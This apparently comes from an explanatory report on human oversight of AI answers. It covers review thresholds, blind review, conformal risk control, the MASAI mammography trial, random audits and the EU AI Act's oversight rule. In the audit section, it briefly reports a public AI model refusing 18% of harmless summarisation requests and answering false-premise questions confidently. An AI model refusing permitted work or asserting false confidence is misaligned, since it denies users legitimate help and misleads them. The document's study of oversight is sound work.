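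### Groups with a high error rate

The invented team's new record format accounts for 600 of the 6,000 confident answers and 120 of the 180 errors. As before, a wrong final answer costs 1,000, a review costs 15, and 1% of answers are still wrong after review. Review is therefore cheaper than accepting the answers whenever a group's error rate is above 2.5%. The error rate is 20% in the new format and 1.1% elsewhere, so the team should review answers in the new format and accept the rest.

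| Policy for the 6,000 confident answers | Reviews | Errors left | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all | 0 | 180 | 180,000 |
| Review all, 1% still wrong | 6,000 | 60 | 150,000 |
| Review the new format, 1% still wrong | 600 | 66 | 75,000 |
| Review the new format, reviewers see the AI's answer and miss 40% of its errors | 600 | 108 | 117,000 |
| Review the new format blind, 5% still wrong | 600 | 90 | 99,000 |
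| Review the new format blind, with a third judge for disagreements | 738 | 73 | 84,000 |

This limit saves more than any other in the example, but it works only for groups the team knows about. The team can see a file's format, but it may not notice that the model misunderstands one kind of contract clause. Error rates measured on small groups are also unreliable. A limit can become unnecessary, for example if the supplier retrains the model on the new format, so the team should keep recording the model's answers in the reviewed group and lift the limit once the error rate is clearly below 2.5%.

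### Blind review and a third judge

The figure of 75,000 is correct only if the reviewers are very good. The 600 answers contain 120 errors, so reviewers must catch at least 95% of them to leave only 6 wrong. In the mammography study described earlier, readers using an AI missed about 45% of the cancers they could find alone. If the team's reviewers see the AI's answers and miss 40% of its errors, 48 remain, and the cost rises to 117,000 even if the reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one.

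Blind review stops the AI's answer from misleading reviewers, but they still make their own mistakes. When blind reviewers get 5% of answers wrong, blind review costs 18,000 less than showing reviewers the AI's answers. If they got 10% wrong, it would cost 12,000 more. The two methods cost the same when blind reviewers get 8% wrong.

Comparing the reviewer's answer with the model's afterwards recovers some of the AI's help. If their errors are unrelated, the two disagree on about 138 of the 600 cases. A third judge who is right on 95% of those leaves about 7 errors, and another 6 get through because the reviewer and the model are both wrong. The judge shouldn't know which answer came from the AI.

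This benefit can disappear if the reviewer and the model make the same mistakes. If the model also made all 30 of the reviewer's errors, the two would agree on those wrong answers and the errors would go unnoticed. The cost would then be about 105,000, slightly more than for blind review alone, because the third judge would sometimes overrule a reviewer who was right.

Breast screening has a working version of this arrangement. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the case went to a consensus conference even when the radiologists had cleared it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, in the same trial, one radiologist plus the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists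 (95% interval 1.00 to 1.09).

### High losses

A team can also decide to review answers regardless of confidence when a wrong answer would be expensive enough. For the old-format answers, of which 1.1% are wrong, review becomes cheaper than accepting them unchecked once a wrong answer would cost about 13,500.

The limit may save little, though. Suppose that 54 of those answers would each cost 100,000 if wrong. Accepting them would cost an average of 60,000 a month, and ordinary review would still cost about 55,000, because reviewers leave 1% of answers wrong and so are hardly more accurate than the model. A slower review that costs 150 per answer and leaves 0.2% wrong would cut the total to about 19,000. The limit is most useful when it leads to a better review, perhaps by two specialists.

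A team has few high-loss cases to grade, so its estimate of the error rate on them is uncertain, which strengthens the argument for a loss limit. Finding no errors in 54 answers, for example, is compatible with an error rate as high as 5.4%. A sender can get around the limit by splitting a large claim into several small ones, so the team should add up related cases before applying it.

### Outside checks

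When the team can test part of an answer with a program or against a reliable source, it can require that test at every level of confidence. Suppose a check on the 5,400 old-format answers catches 20 of the 60 errors and wrongly flags 1% of the right answers. Reviewers would read about 73 flagged answers at a cost of roughly 1,100, and the team would avoid nearly 20,000 in losses. The check would be worth running if it cost less than about 3 per answer.

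Such checks need updating, because one written for last year's regulations will flag some right answers and pass some wrong ones. They also cover only part of most cases, so the other limits should still apply to an answer that passes.

### Senders with a motive to deceive

Error rates from ordinary inputs don't apply to adversarial ones, so a team can set separate limits for cases where the sender has a motive to deceive. It can identify these cases by asking who would benefit from a wrong answer, which is easier than guessing who is dishonest. For answers that benefit the sender, the team could set a lower loss limit, require an outside check and keep the confidence scores secret.

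The team should also watch for similar cases from the same sender. If a sender finds an error worth 1,000 and submits 100 similar cases, the team loses 100,000. Sending every similar case after the third to a person would reduce the loss to about 3,000.

However, most people who stand to gain are honest, and they would wait longer for an answer. Honest cases can also resemble each other. After a storm, hundreds of households may file nearly identical claims, and a limit on copies would send almost all of them to review.

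### What conformal risk control guarantees

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold that keeps the average rate of some loss at or below a target α. It is related to conformal prediction, the method mentioned earlier that produces sets of labels. The team first grades n past cases. For a threshold t, let ℓᵢ(t) be 1 if the rule would have accepted answer i and the answer was wrong, and 0 otherwise. The team then picks the lowest t for which

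[ℓ₁(t) + … + ℓₙ(t) + 1] / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 counts the next, ungraded case as an accepted error. If that case comes from the same source as the graded ones, its chance of being an accepted error is guaranteed to be at most α.

The guarantee would hold if someone had graded all n + 1 cases and picked the lowest threshold at which at most a share α of them were accepted errors. Any of the cases could equally well have come last, so the last one's chance of being an accepted error at that threshold would be at most α. The team's actual threshold is at least as high, because the team assumed the worst about the ungraded case. Raising the threshold can only remove accepted errors, so the guarantee still holds, whether or not the model's confidence is calibrated.

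With a target of 1% and 1,000 graded cases, the rule may accept at most 9 wrong answers, since (9 + 1) / 1,001 is just under 1%. With fewer than 99 graded cases, it can't accept any answers, because the same formula gives more than 1% even with zero errors.

The guarantee covers accepted errors as a share of all cases, which is 1.8% for the invented team. It doesn't cover the team's confident error rate of 3%. That rate can rise when the threshold rises, so the argument above doesn't hold for it. The guarantee is also an average over possible samples and future cases, so one group of cases can have a very high error rate if the others have low ones.

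The method's weak point is its assumption that future cases resemble past ones, which statisticians call exchangeability. Suppose the team had graded 1,000 cases before the new format arrived. At its threshold of 95%, it would have found about 7 accepted errors, which gives 8 / 1,001, or 0.8%, below a target of 1%. Once the new format makes up a tenth of cases, accepted errors rise to 1.8% of the total, and the method includes no check that would detect the increase. If the team knows how the mix has changed, it can give more weight to graded cases of the kinds that have become more common, but this requires some graded cases in the new format, which the team wouldn't yet have.

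### A deference policy in Swedish breast screening

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a deference policy on 105,934 women in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. It randomly assigned the women to that practice or to a procedure in which an AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the policy, in which a commercial system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, and readers were instructed to recall any woman in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious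 false alarm. The researchers also set a safety limit in advance. After 80,000 women had enrolled, radiologists with AI support had to be finding more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women, and they were finding 6.1.

A radiologist read every examination in MASAI, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself. The trial is evidence about reducing human review, and it gives little support to a rule that removes human review, as the invented team's does.

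The policy reduced total readings by 44.2% compared with the standard group, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Only 7.2% of examinations in the AI group received a score of 10. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it, with similar numbers of false alarms (772 and 765).

#### Cancers found between screenings

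An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Some interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram and others grew later, so their number is an imperfect count of screening's misses. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026:

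| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had planned to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did. The trial doesn't establish that the policy reduces interval cancers, although the AI group also had fewer large and fewer aggressive ones.

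Sensitivity improved mostly because radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening. There were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have appeared within two years, interval cancers should have fallen much more. Some would probably have been found later, and others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which makes widespread overdiagnosis less likely.

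#### What the readers saw

Readers knew the AI's risk score from the start, so their review was not blind. The researchers chose this design hoping readers would look harder at high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. For scores of 8 to 10, the system also marked suspicious areas, but readers first examined the image without the marks.

The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women the AI had placed in the highest risk category, despite the instruction to recall them unless the finding was obviously false. In the laboratory studies, by contrast, readers followed wrong ratings. But the trial changed the number of readers, the information about risk and the marks at the same time, so it can't show which change helped.

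Radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers with AI support and 40 without it, although they found more cancers overall with it. Lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram. The lower count with AI could easily be due to chance, but a screening programme that adopts the policy should count these cancers separately. The trial also used only one AI product and one make of mammography machine, and all the reading took place at a single hospital unit. Lund University says that many Swedish regions have already started using AI-supported screening.

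### Why audits must be random

The MASAI researchers could count interval cancers because cancer usually becomes apparent eventually and a Swedish registry records it. Few organisations have a similar way to find missed errors. Corrections made by reviewers are recorded, but nobody checks the answers a rule accepts, so errors in them go unrecorded unless someone complains. Lowering the threshold for acceptance could make the team's error log look better, because fewer answers would reach the people who record errors.

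The team therefore needs to check a random sample of accepted answers. Checking the most suspicious answers finds more errors per hour, but it can't measure the error rate among the rest. A team can do both if it keeps the results separate. It can also sample rare or high-loss groups more heavily if it corrects for this when calculating the overall rate.

Auditors should answer without seeing the AI's answers, for the same reason reviewers should. If they saw the AI's answers and missed 40% of its errors, they would measure an error rate of 0.7% when the true rate was 1.1%.

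A supplier's test results can't replace this audit, since they may describe a different version of the model. Pandey and colleagues tested the version of Apple's model that outside developers can use, because Apple's published results covered a private version adapted to particular tasks. On 110 questions with a false premise, such as those about something that doesn't exist, the public version gave a confident answer 69% of the time. It also refused 18% of harmless requests to summarise a text.

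### Setting an alarm

Once the new format goes to reviewers, the team accepts 5,400 answers a month, of which 1.1% are wrong. A random check of 300 should find about 3 errors. To decide how many errors should trigger an alarm, the team can calculate the chance of finding k or more when a share p of answers is wrong:

P(k or more) = Σ C(300, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to 300

Here C(300, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of 300.

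| Errors that trigger the alarm | Chance of a false alarm in a month | Chance of catching a doubled rate | Chance of catching a tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 66% | 94% |
| 8 | 2% | 35% | 78% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 13% | 54% |

An alarm at 8 errors is a reasonable choice. It would go off falsely about once every four years and would catch a tripled error rate within two months 95% of the time. It would have had a 68% chance of going off in the first month of the new format. It is poor at catching a doubled rate, but the team can add an alarm at 18 errors over three months, which would catch a doubling about 70% of the time and go off falsely in just over 1% of quarters.

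If each check costs 15, the audit costs 4,500 a month. If the error rate tripled, the 120 additional errors a month would cost 120,000, more than two years of audits.

#### When the alarm sounds

The team should first have an expert recheck the errors, in case the auditors were wrong. It should then use the clustering ratio described earlier to check whether the errors share a format, subject, sender or date, and send any suspicious group for review immediately.

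It is more expensive to stop accepting answers altogether. Reviewing the 5,400 answers costs 135,000 a month, while accepting them costs 60,000 at the usual error rate and 180,000 at three times that rate. Stopping would therefore waste 75,000 a month if the error rate were normal and save 45,000 if it had tripled. If the rate triples in one month out of 50, slightly more than half of the alarms at 8 errors will be false, caused by chance. Unless the possible harm is severe, it makes sense to spend another 4,500 on a second random sample first. If that also contains far more than 3 errors, the team should stop accepting answers until it finds the cause.

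Likely causes include a new version of the model, an edited prompt, a changed form and a new regulation. The team should also recheck the answers it has accepted since the last normal audit, at least in the affected group, and correct the wrong ones where it can. It should grade a new sample before accepting answers again, because any repair will look good on the cases that prompted it.

### When the safeguards do harm

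The main objection to all these limits is that they cost money and can bring back under-reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues name distrust from past errors as one possible cause of under-reliance, and a monthly list of the AI's mistakes could create that distrust among reviewers if it omits the number of answers the AI got right.

The objection is correct wherever the model is more accurate than the reviewed answers would be. If the team sent the 5,400 old-format answers to blind reviewers who got 10% wrong and whose answers were final, errors would rise from 60 to 540. Even if the reviewers got only 1% wrong, the team would spend 81,000 to avoid 6 errors.

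It is much weaker for the new format. Reviewing those 600 answers costs 9,000, so review is worthwhile if it removes at least 9 more errors than it adds. Reviewers who miss 40% of the AI's errors still correct 72, so review would be worthwhile unless they also changed more than 63 of the 480 right answers, or about 13%, to wrong ones. The team can measure this by recording how often review corrects a wrong answer and how often it makes a right answer wrong.

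Random audits are harder to object to because they leave nearly all accepted answers alone. Their cost hardly depends on the number of answers, since 300 checks are about as informative for 500,000 answers as for 5,400. They can still be poor value for a small team or when errors are trivial. If a wrong answer cost 10 instead of 1,000, a tripled error rate would cost an extra 1,200 a month, which is less than the audit would cost.

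### The EU rule on human oversight

Some organisations in the European Union will have to provide for human oversight whether or not it saves them money. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include certain products covered by EU safety law and systems for a list of sensitive uses. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

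The article sets no maximum error rate and does not mention blind review or random audits. It requires oversight to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and doesn't generally require a person to check every output. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, however confident the system is. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

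None of this applies yet, because EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because technical standards were late. According to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October 2026, only one of the supporting standards had appeared, on quality management.

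There is still no settled way to judge whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining clear standards for it as a challenge. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, requires the Commission to issue guidance by 2 September 2027 on how developers should plan to monitor high-risk systems in use.
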